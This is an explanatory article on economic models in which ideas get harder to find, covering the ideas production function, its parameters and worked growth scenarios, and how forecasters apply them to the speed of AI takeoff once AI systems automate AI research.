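# Models in which ideas get harder to find, and their use in forecasting AI takeoff speed

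## Background: research effort, research output and takeoff

In some economic models of long-run growth, ideas get harder to find. Each advance in technology takes more research than the one before, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. Economists first built these models to try to explain why living standards rise. AI forecasters have since used them to work out whether progress will speed up or fade now that AI systems do part of the research that improves AI.

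The computer chip is the standard example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years. The pattern held for nearly half a century from 1971, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing chip firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If each researcher had kept adding as much to the growth rate as in 1971, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every six weeks by the end of the period.

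### Level, growth rate and effort

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The technology level is how good the technology is at a given time, measured for chips by the number of transistors per chip. The growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. Research effort is the number of researchers working at a given time. Between 1971 and 2014, transistors per chip doubled every two years, which raised the technology level by a factor of about three million. The growth rate stayed constant over that period, while research effort rose 18-fold.

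A constant growth rate can produce enormous absolute gains. Doubling a chip's transistor count from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 1,000 transistors, while doubling it from one million to two million adds a million. Measured in transistors added, a chip researcher in 2014 achieved far more than one in 1971. What fell by a factor of 18 is research productivity, which economists define as the growth rate divided by research effort, or the proportional improvement per researcher per year.

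Measuring ideas in proportions is a convention. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in the working-paper version of the chip study, where they remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Researchers may be as able as they ever were, but the next doubling takes more of them than the last one did.

A quantity that grows exponentially at a steady rate doubles in a fixed length of time. Growth theorists often state such rates in log points, which measure the change in the quantity's natural logarithm. One doubling is 0.69 log points, so a technology that doubles every year grows at 0.69 log points a year, and chip technology, which doubles every two years, grows at about 0.35. Bloom and colleagues write this as 35 percent a year, although the level rises by 41 percent each year. The two figures are nearly equal at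 low rates, but the gap between them widens as growth gets faster, and some growth rates in AI are very high.

Log points are convenient because growth in successive years can be added. Over 43 years of Moore's law, chip density grew by about 15 log points, or 21.5 doublings. Research effort in chips grew by roughly 0.07 log points a year, or one doubling a decade, so density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. That is a good return on research by most standards, but research productivity still halved about every ten years.

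### Why growth depends on ideas

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains why growth theory gives research so much weight. Jones, one of the four economists who wrote the chip study, reviews the work for which the economist Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize. Romer divided the world into objects and ideas. Only one person at a time can use an object, such as a machine or an hour of a surgeon's time, but any number of people can use an idea at once. Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason.

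One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a solution of cheap salts and a little sugar in water that saves children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. The recipe does not run out as more parents use it, and neither does a chip design as more assembly lines use it.

Suppose a firm wants to double its output of computers. It can build a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers, and it does not have to invent the computer again. Doubling these objects is enough to double output, so if the firm also improves the design, output more than doubles. Adding objects alone cannot sustain growth per person, because one more computer makes only one more worker productive, and a growing workforce needs ever more computers just to keep output per worker from falling. The first spreadsheet program, however, made any number of workers more productive. Income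 per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person.

Patents can restrict who uses an idea, and people can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete. But a larger total number of researchers can still make everyone better off. Romer's 1990 model also assumed that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. Many later models kept that assumption, which the history of chips contradicts.

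### Computing power and software

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power (more or better chips) to train and run their systems. They can also improve the software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much a system gets out of a given stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and concentrate on software because it can improve faster. A company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

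Romer's distinction between ideas and objects applies fairly well to AI. A better training algorithm is an idea, so the company that has it can use it on every chip it owns. Chips are objects, so an hour of a chip's time used for one job can't be used for another. Hardware involves both, since a chip design is an idea and a chip factory is an object. For this reason, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat software, chip technology and chip production separately in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

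Software quality is harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip. The usual measure is efficiency. If a new method lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an equally capable system, the level of the software has doubled. Many improvements instead let the system do work it could not do before. Davidson and colleagues convert these into the same unit by counting an improvement as one doubling if it helps AI research as much as a doubling of running efficiency would. This conversion takes judgement, so any statement about how fast AI software progresses depends partly on judgement too. But it allows AI software to be described in the same terms as chips, with a level, a growth rate and an amount of research effort.

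### Takeoff speed

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI systems reach and then surpass human ability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea, which is older than the term, to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

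Writers define takeoff speed differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online survey of the term, lists about a dozen usages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond humanity's combined abilities. He called a takeoff fast if this took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson, in earlier work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

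The same events can count as a fast takeoff under one of these definitions and a slow one under another. AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies while world output, which also depends on factories, building sites and regulators, lagged years behind. The models of research below are about capabilities, so takeoff speed here means how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI does most AI research.

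A natural unit for the speed of AI progress is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that happen in one year. If the rate doubles, a developer gets two years of progress in one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such a measure in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not just from more computing power.

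An AI tool that doubles every researcher's output and never improves again raises the growth rate once. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this initial speed-up from acceleration, a term they use only when each advance of a given size arrives sooner than the one before it. They also ask how suddenly research would switch from humans to AI, how high the growth rate could go, and where the process would level off. A forecast of takeoff speed requires some view on all of these, so two forecasters who agree that AI will speed up research can still predict very different takeoff speeds.

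### Which way the feedback runs

The researchers who kept Moore's law going were trained at universities. Better chips gave them better design tools but did not produce more chip researchers. AI systems, however, can do AI research themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems.

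Additional AI labour speeds up progress in this loop, while the rising difficulty of each further advance slows it down. *What if we could automate invention?*, an essay from the economics newsletter New Things Under the Sun, illustrates this without equations. It compares technology to a staircase on which every step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, civilisation climbs one step a century indefinitely. If their number stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the one before.

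Now suppose that robots do the inventing, and that each step up makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many of them. Each step is twice as hard as the last, but ten times as many inventors work on it, so it takes a fifth of the time. If the first step takes 100 years, the second takes 20, the third takes 4, and the fourth takes less than one. These numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. If each step less than doubled the number of robots, progress would slow down even with every inventor automated.

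The essay's robots need only time. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, includes tasks that AI may not be able to do, and can involve months of training for a large model. Chan and colleagues list these, along with rising difficulty, as factors that could slow progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, examines whether software progress alone could keep accelerating with the stock of hardware held constant. This is the most demanding version of the question, and such acceleration is called a "software intelligence explosion".

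The answer matters to forecasters because it determines how much warning the world gets. If several years of advances arrive within months, governments and companies have less time to test each system before it helps to build the next one. Ord adds that the same acceleration would widen the gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind. If the rising difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the boost from better AI, automating AI research still produces a burst of progress, but the burst fades and leaves more time to adapt.

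The feedback loop between AI and AI research has already begun. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, and considered futures ranging from a stall to AI systems that build their successors unaided. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reported in November that Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research. METR's investigators ruled out extra computing power as the cause, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

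Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. Because of this ambiguity, two researchers at METR (2026) dropped it as a technical term and asked how strong the feedback is. Within that feedback loop, they are most uncertain about how much a more capable model would raise the rate of algorithmic progress. The question is whether, once AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement adds research effort faster than it makes the next improvement harder to find, and how quickly capabilities would rise as a result.

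## The idea production equation

Economists describe the balance between research effort and rising difficulty with one equation, which many of them call the ideas production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which the technology level, A, rises. L is research effort, measured as the number of researchers. The other three symbols are constants: δ (delta) sets the overall pace, λ (lambda) determines how progress changes when more people work at once, and β (beta) determines how it changes as the technology improves.

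### What each term does

If a laboratory has 100 researchers and a technology level of 100 that is rising by 10 a year, or 10 percent, doubling δ would double that rate and change nothing else. The value of δ also depends on the units used to measure technology, so counting transistors in thousands instead of single units changes δ but not λ or β.

L is a single number, so the equation treats any two groups of researchers with the same total effort as equivalent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak AI model can substitute for a strong one. The equation is easier to defend when the mix of talent stays roughly the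 same and only the number of researchers changes.

The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, hiring another 100 researchers doubles the laboratory's pace, from 10 a year to 20. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, to 14 a year. The laboratory would then need 400 researchers in total to reach 20. Economists call this shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect. It can arise when two teams race to the same discovery and only one adds anything new.

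The difficulty parameter, β, applies to the technology level. Suppose the laboratory keeps its 100 researchers until the level has doubled to 200. Its pace at that point depends on β:

| β | Gain per year at level 200 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 7% |
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5% |

When β is 0.5 and A has doubled, the same researchers add more each year than they used to, but not enough to keep the growth rate at 10 percent. When β is 1 they add the same amount as before, and when it is 2 they add half as much. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed staff, this rate falls as A grows whenever β is above zero.

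### Romer's model

Romer's 1990 model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. The equation becomes dA/dt = δ L A, and the growth rate is δL. If δL equals 0.02, technology grows by 2 percent a year as long as the research staff stays the same size.

In that model, A is the number of designs for new kinds of capital goods, and each design makes later research more productive. Romer compares an engineer working today with one who had the same amount of education a century earlier. Today's engineer produces more because she can use the solutions to every design problem solved since then. For growth to stay constant, this benefit has to increase in exact proportion to A.

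Romer chose that proportion partly to simplify the mathematics, and acknowledged that it made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If the help grew more slowly than A, growth would slow down. Romer left the question of whether research opportunities were running out to empirical work, but saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

In this model, the growth rate equals δL, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. A government that permanently raised the share of people in research would permanently raise the growth rate.

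### Jones's objection

Charles Jones (1995) checked this prediction against postwar data. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If Romer's equation were right, American productivity growth would have risen about fivefold and Japanese growth more than threefold. Jones found that productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

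Ideas cross borders, so a single country's research staff may be the wrong measure of the effort behind its growth. Jones pointed out that research staff had grown exponentially in all four countries, so adding them together gives the same result. Something else might have slowed growth, but it would have had to get exponentially stronger to cancel out the growth in research, and Jones could think of no plausible candidate.

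A lower λ does not make the model fit the data either. With β at zero and λ at 0.5, a fivefold increase in staff should still have more than doubled the growth rate. In this equation, growth can stay flat while effort rises only if β is above zero.

Jones therefore kept the rest of Romer's model and replaced A on the right-hand side with A raised to a power below one. In the resulting model, published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. A research subsidy permanently raises the level of technology but speeds up growth only temporarily. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It comes from research but lasts only if research effort keeps growing.

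### Why β might be above zero

The simplest reason ideas get harder to find is that researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, and can make each only once. Economists call this "fishing out". Tadepalli gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Both brought large gains, but a developer that has made these changes has to look elsewhere for the next improvement.

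*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) derives the rising difficulty of finding ideas from a model of search. Researchers draw new production techniques at random from a fixed pool, and a technique is useful only if it beats the best one found so far. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), explains why useful draws become rarer. Whatever the spread of quality in the pool, the nth draw has a one in n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the second draw has a one in two chance and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance.

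Adding up these chances gives about 5 record-breaking techniques in the first 100 draws and about 10 in the first 10,000. Increasing search a hundredfold less than doubles the number of breakthroughs, so a steady flow of them takes exponentially growing effort. Kortum meant the model to explain why, by his account, American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment had risen sixfold.

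How much each breakthrough adds does depend on the distribution of quality in the pool. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of rare but excellent techniques, each new record improves on the last by the same percentage on average. Productivity growth is then proportional to the growth rate of the total stock of past research. In the notation used above, this model has λ = 1 and β > 0.

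The Pareto distribution is a strong assumption, because it requires extremely good techniques to be fairly common. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that distributions with much thinner tails also produce exponential growth if researchers search through combinations of existing ideas, because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

Research can also get harder even if plenty of good ideas remain. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) argues that because every inventor is born knowing nothing, each generation has more to learn as knowledge accumulates. Inventors must either study for longer before they can add anything, or specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Either response lowers what one person can achieve.

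American patent records from 1975 to 1999 fit this account. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which inventors first patented rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The records did not include ages, so Jones found them for about 55,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes to a public database of birthdays. These inventors were not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also appear within this group.

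In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as fishing out. But the distinction could matter for AI, because every human researcher has to be educated separately, whereas a developer can train an AI system once and run many copies. If a large part of β in the wider economy comes from the need to educate each researcher, that part may not apply to AI researchers, although fishing out still would.

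### The help from earlier ideas

Past discoveries also make research easier. Romer's example is an inventor who patents a widget. Nobody else can sell widgets without permission, but anyone can read the patent and use what they learn to design something different. Economists call this effect "standing on shoulders", after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones adds that researchers must first learn what is already known before they can build on it.

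The exponent on A, 1−β, combines the help that earlier work gives to new research with the forces that make research harder. In Romer's model, the help is proportional to A and nothing offsets it, so the exponent is 1. Fishing out and the burden of knowledge reduce the exponent by β. A β of 0.5 could mean that ideas are running out slowly and earlier work helps a little, or that ideas are running out quickly and earlier work helps a lot. Data on A and L alone cannot distinguish these cases.

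Chips show that both forces can be strong at once. Each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher in 1971, even though research productivity had fallen. If λ is 1, β for chips is about 0.2, so the exponent on A is 0.8. Earlier advances helped later researchers enormously, but slightly too little to keep research productivity constant.

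Since β is a net figure, it could also be negative. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports that Klüppel and Knott put the exponent on A between 1.02 and 1.24 in American data, which would make β slightly negative. Klüppel and Knott agree that research productivity has fallen, but suspect that the cause is how firms and universities organise research. However, they estimate λ at −0.1, which taken literally means that hiring more researchers slows progress. That is hard to believe as a general rule, and it suggests that with their method they may be attributing to λ some of the decline that other economists attribute to β.

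### Cumulative effort and the returns to research

The equation gives the pace of research at one moment. To find the level that a whole history of research produces, multiply both sides by A^(β−1):

A^(β−1) dA/dt = δ L^λ

When β is above zero, the left side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Adding up both sides from time 0 to time t gives the integrated form:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βδ × (the sum of L^λ over time)

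If λ is 1, the sum on the right is the total number of researcher-years worked since time 0. The technology level raised to the power β increases linearly with that total.

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. When β is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. When β is 0.2, the figure for chips, it takes about 15 percent more. In Romer's model, β is zero, so every doubling takes the same number of researcher-years.

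The integrated form also implies that doubling total research effort doubles A 1/β times, if λ is 1 and research has been going on long enough for the starting level of A to be negligible. For example, if β is 0.5, the square root of A is proportional to total effort, so doubling effort quadruples A, which is two doublings. If β is 2, doubling effort raises A by a factor of only about 1.4, or half a doubling.

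When λ is below 1, it matters how the extra effort arrives. If the research staff grows at a steady rate, total effort and the number of researchers working at any one time double together. The sum of L^λ then rises by a factor of 2^λ, so A rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The number of doublings is λ/β, which economists call the returns to research and write as r:

r = λ/β

If λ and β are both 0.5, for example, r is 1, and the technology level doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. A laboratory that doubled its total effort by keeping the same staff for twice as long would do better, because it would not add to the duplication of work. Its technology would double 1/β times, or twice in this example. Forecasters mostly use r because research staff have grown, and because AI would add effort by putting more researchers to work at once.

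### What the data can pin down

The value of β depends on how one measures the technology. Suppose one engineer counts all the transistors on a square chip, and another counts only those along one edge. The total is the square of the edge count, so each time the edge count doubles, the total doubles twice. If β is 0.2 for the total, it is 0.4 for the edge count, even though both measures are valid and describe the same chips and the same research.

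The returns to research change too, from 5 for the total to 2.5 for the edge count, so a value of r means little unless its author specifies what is doubling. For AI, the natural choice is to let A be the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. Then r compares doublings of research labour produced with doublings of research labour used. Tadepalli gets the same result without fixing a unit, by multiplying λ/β by an exponent for how fast AI labour per chip rises with A. Changing the unit alters that exponent and β by the same factor, so the product stays the same.

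Even with the unit settled, steady trends do not reveal λ and β separately. The growth rate is δ L^λ A^(−β), and for it to stay constant, the boost from growing effort has to cancel the drag from rising difficulty exactly. If L grows at rate n and A at rate g, this requires λn = βg, and therefore:

λ/β = g/n

For chips this is 0.35 divided by 0.07, so r is about 5. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2, a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1, and a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.05 all fit this history perfectly.

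These pairs imply very different rates of progress when research effort changes suddenly. If effort rose tenfold overnight, progress would be ten times as fast with a λ of 1, about three times as fast with 0.5, and less than twice as fast with 0.25. Automating AI research could produce such a jump. A forecaster who knows only r therefore can't calculate the initial speed-up, and needs separate evidence about λ, such as data from a period when research effort changed abruptly.

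### Notation

Different papers write the same quantities in different ways:

| Symbol | Meaning | Notation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A | Technology level | |
| L | Research effort | H_A in Romer; R in Tadepalli |
| δ | Constant that sets the overall pace | |
| λ | Duplication parameter | Kortum uses λ for the Pareto parameter, which plays the role of r |
| β | Difficulty parameter | |
| 1−β | Exponent on A | φ in Jones and in Almeida and colleagues |
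| r = λ/β | Returns to research | r in Eth and Davidson |
| 1+λ−β | Exponent on A once AI supplies all the labour | r in Ord |

The two uses of r are easy to mix up. Eth and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's study of a software intelligence explosion, use it for λ/β. Ord considers AI systems that do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, so that research effort equals C times A. Substituting this for L gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β), and Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, which puts both versions of r above 1. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they can differ. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is 2 for Eth and Davidson and 1.25 for Ord.

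## Progress with constant, growing and shrinking numbers of researchers

The idea production equation gives the pace of research at one moment. Later progress depends on whether research effort grows, stays constant or shrinks. The same numbers can illustrate all three cases: λ is 0.75, β is 2.4, and research effort has been growing by 4.3 percent a year. These are roughly the values Bloom and colleagues use for the American economy since 1930, though they assumed λ rather than measured it.

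The growth rate of technology, g, equals δ L^λ A^(−β). If research effort grows at rate n, the term L^λ grows at rate λn. Meanwhile A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg, because technology is advancing and ideas are getting harder to find. The growth rate therefore changes at a proportional rate of:

(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

The first term on the right is the boost from additional researchers, and the second is the drag from rising difficulty. Each case below uses a different value of n. In the table, technology starts at a level of 1 and grows by 1.34 percent a year before anything changes.

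| Research effort | Growth rate at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years | Technology level after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.3% a year | 1.34% | 1.34% | 1.34% | 3.8 |
| Grows 1% a year | 1.34% | 0.66% | 0.49% | 2.1 |
| Stays constant | 1.34% | 0.51% | 0.32% | 1.8 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.34% | 0.39% | 0.19% | 1.6 |
| Jumps tenfold, then grows 4.3% a year | 7.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 7.8 |

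### Growing research effort

Growth is steady when the boost and the drag cancel, which happens at:

g = λn/β

With the numbers above, this is 0.75 × 4.3 ÷ 2.4, or about 1.34 percent a year. Growth approaches this rate from any starting point. If technology grows faster, the drag exceeds the boost and slows it down, and if it grows more slowly, the boost is larger and growth picks up.

Neither δ nor the number of researchers appears in the formula. A world with ten million researchers ends up with better technology than a world with one million, but both grow equally fast in the long run if their numbers of researchers grow at the same rate.

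The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimates that new ideas have added about one percentage point a year to American growth since the 1950s. He attributes about two-thirds of that to a rising share of people working in research, and a third to growth in the labour force. The split is a rough calculation that depends on an assumed value for the returns to research. But the share of people in research cannot exceed 100 percent, so the growth that comes from raising it must eventually end.

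If the share of the labour force doing research stops rising, research effort grows by 1 percent a year, in line with the labour force. In the worked example, the steady growth rate of technology then falls from 1.34 to 0.31 percent a year, and actual growth takes about 28 years to fall halfway to the new rate.

Growth in research employment may already be slowing. Jones reports that research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year in the United States between 1981 and 2003, and by 2.1 percent a year from then until 2018. If that slowdown were permanent and worldwide, long-run growth would fall by the same proportion, 38 percent. But for the rich countries of the OECD together with China and Russia, the growth rate fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. How much the broader figure matters depends on how much of China's research produces ideas new to the world.

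Better researchers could in principle substitute for more researchers. Education makes each person more productive, but people can only spend so many years studying. If every generation of researchers gets 20 years of schooling, that schooling doesn't make one generation more productive than the last. Jones therefore doubts that education can substitute for a growing workforce indefinitely.

### Constant research effort

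If the number of researchers stops growing, n is zero and only the drag remains. The growth rate then falls according to:

g(t) = g0/(1 + βg0t)

Here g0 is the growth rate at the moment the workforce stops growing, and t is the time since then. Growth has halved when βg0t reaches 1. If growth was steady beforehand, βg0 equals λn, where n is the earlier growth rate of effort, so the halving time is 1/(λn). In the worked example this is 1 ÷ (0.75 × 0.043), or about 31 years. The second halving takes another 62 years, because ideas get harder to find more slowly when progress slows.

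Adding up this growth gives the technology level:

A(t) = A0(1 + βg0t)^(1/β)

After a century with a constant workforce, technology has improved 1.8-fold, which would have taken about 45 years at the old rate. If the workforce had kept growing, technology would have improved 3.8-fold. With the constant workforce, technology doubles after 133 years, and the next doubling takes another 700, because each doubling requires 2^2.4, or about 5.3, times as much research as the last.

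With a constant number of researchers, progress slows but does not stop, and given enough time they can reach any level of technology. The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" can wrongly suggest that ideas are about to run out.

### A one-off increase in researchers

Suppose the research workforce jumps tenfold overnight and then continues to grow by 4.3 percent a year. Because some of the new researchers duplicate each other's work, technology growth rises by a factor of only 10^0.75, or about 5.6, from 1.34 to 7.6 percent a year.

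The larger workforce also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth starts to fall at once. Jones derives the time it takes for half of the extra growth to disappear:

t = ln((g0 + g*)/g0)/(βg*)

In this formula, g0 is the growth rate just after the jump and g* is the steady rate. For the tenfold jump, the formula gives about five years. Growth eventually returns to 1.34 percent, and technology ends up higher than it would have been without the jump by a factor of 10^(λ/β), or about 2.05.

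Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect would be a permanent change in the growth rate, which in this model requires a permanent change in n, λ or β. Even without the jump, a workforce growing by 4.3 percent a year would become ten times larger in about 54 years. The jump makes it that large immediately, so in the long run technology settles about 54 years ahead of its old path.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay on what AI researchers might do for the economy, says that more researchers typically lead to more growth in economic models. Its example is Romer's equation, in which adding researchers raises growth permanently. When β is above zero, adding researchers still raises growth, but only temporarily.

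*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model that also includes factories, savings and research spending. It proves that changing the share of people or savings that goes into research changes the long-run level of output but not long-run growth. A larger share may not raise output, because it leaves fewer workers to produce goods or less money for factories and machines. Growth on the steady path depends on how fast the population grows and on the exponents in the model's equations.

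A level effect can still be large, and it can take a long time to arrive. Jones calculates how long growth that starts at 2 percent a year takes to fall halfway back to a steady rate of 1 percent. It takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2, the figure for chips. In the second case, people living through the first few decades could not easily distinguish the temporary increase in growth from a permanent one.

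The same paper considers what would happen if China, India and other countries developed enough for the world to have three or seven times as many researchers. With returns to research of about a third, income would end up 1.4 or 1.9 times as high. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot for an economy that grows by 2 percent a year.

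To keep progress at a higher rate, research effort has to jump and then grow faster than before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about how society could cope with very rapid technological change, calculates the effort needed for a century of progress in a decade. It uses the same λ and β as above and starts with effort growing by 4 percent a year. To make progress ten times as fast at once, effort has to rise about 21.5-fold, since duplication wastes part of the increase. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the old rate, to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. By the end of the decade, research effort is about 620 times its original level.

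Without that continued growth, even a big jump in the number of researchers gives only a temporary lead. If the workforce in the worked example jumped tenfold and then stayed at its new size, technology would be ahead of the old path for about 88 years and behind it from then on.

### Shrinking research effort

Jones (2022) asks in *The End of Economic Growth?* what these models predict if the population falls. A decline is plausible because a constant population requires slightly more than two children per woman, and the average is 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, according to United Nations figures from 2019. In the simplest version of the model, everyone has some chance of producing ideas, so research effort shrinks along with the population.

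If effort shrinks at rate η, the technology level approaches a ceiling:

A* = A0(1 + βg0/(λη))^(1/β)

If the number of researchers in the worked example falls by 1 percent a year, the term in brackets is 5.3 and the ceiling is about twice technology's starting level. Technology gets halfway there in about 65 years.

The ceiling exists because the total amount of future research is finite. A workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year will, in total, do only as many researcher-years of work as the present workforce would do in 100 years. Because a smaller workforce duplicates less work, this total is as productive as 133 years of research by the present workforce. A constant workforce takes 133 years to double the technology level, so the shrinking one approaches that doubling but never reaches it.

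Over the first century, technology improves almost as much with a shrinking number of researchers (1.6-fold) as with a constant number (1.8-fold). But it continues to improve without limit if the number stays constant, and levels off if the number shrinks. Jones calls the latter outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

When population shrinks, income also levels off in Romer's model, where ideas do not get harder to find, but at a higher level. For an economy where productivity growth and population decline both start at 1 percent a year, Jones calculates that income would level off 170 percent above its present level if β were zero, as in Romer's model, and 60 to 90 percent above it if β were between 2 and 3.

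A longer version of the model lets families choose how many children to have. Parents do not consider that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this, but if it waits too long, the population will be small relative to the stock of knowledge. Another person then adds so little to that stock that even the best policy lets the population keep shrinking.

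Jones does not present this as a forecast. The model assumes that people never lose knowledge. If they lost some each year, living standards would fall instead of levelling off. AI could also take over enough research for growth to continue with fewer people.

### A hiring freeze at an AI laboratory

The rule for a constant workforce also applies to AI companies, but on a much shorter time scale. Tadepalli estimates from staff growth at leading AI laboratories that research input has grown by about 0.86 log points a year, or a doubling every ten months.

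Suppose such a laboratory stops hiring, and people are its only research input. If its software progress had been steady until then, the time for the pace of progress to halve is again 1/(λn), which is about 1.2 years if λ is 1 and about 1.9 years if λ is 0.6. A lower λ means more duplicated work, so the researchers the laboratory did not hire would have contributed less, and progress slows more gradually.

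In the five years after the freeze, the laboratory would make as much progress as it used to make in 1.9 years if λ is 1, or in 2.5 years if λ is 0.6. Neither result requires an estimate of β or of how fast the software was improving. A higher β makes ideas harder to find with each advance, but it also implies slower steady progress before the freeze, and the two effects cancel.

The halving time for the whole economy was 31 years, and nearly all of the difference comes from how fast effort had been growing. A field that has relied on doubling its workforce every ten months slows down quickly when the doubling stops. A real laboratory would probably slow down less, because it could keep adding computing power for experiments and use better AI systems to help its staff.

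The extra pace from a one-off increase in productivity fades just as fast. Suppose a new tool makes every researcher ten times as productive and never improves again, while staff numbers keep growing as before. If λ is 1, half of the extra pace is gone in about six weeks. If λ is 0.6, the initial increase in pace is smaller and takes about five months to halve. In both cases the laboratory ends up about 2.7 years ahead of its old path, because its workforce would have taken that long to grow tenfold.

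The result would be different if the tool kept improving as the technology advanced, because progress would then increase effort.

### Which results depend on the form of the equation

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that λ and β stay the same however much effort or technology changes, so that A and L are raised to fixed powers in the equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much the yearly gain in technology, dA/dt, rises when the technology level rises by 1 percent and the number of researchers stays fixed. The growth rate falls if the gain rises by less than 1 percent, stays constant if it rises by exactly 1 percent, and increases if it rises by more.

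The slowdown under a constant workforce therefore requires only that the figure stays below 1 percent, a much weaker condition than a constant β. The halving times of 31 years, and of 1.2 or 1.9 years for an AI laboratory, are correct only if λ and β are roughly constant over the period. If difficulty rose more steeply as the technology improved, progress would fade faster than the formula predicts.

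The ceiling on progress with a shrinking workforce is also fairly robust, though its height depends on β. Total progress is finite if future research adds up to a finite amount of useful effort and technology does not make further proportional gains easier.

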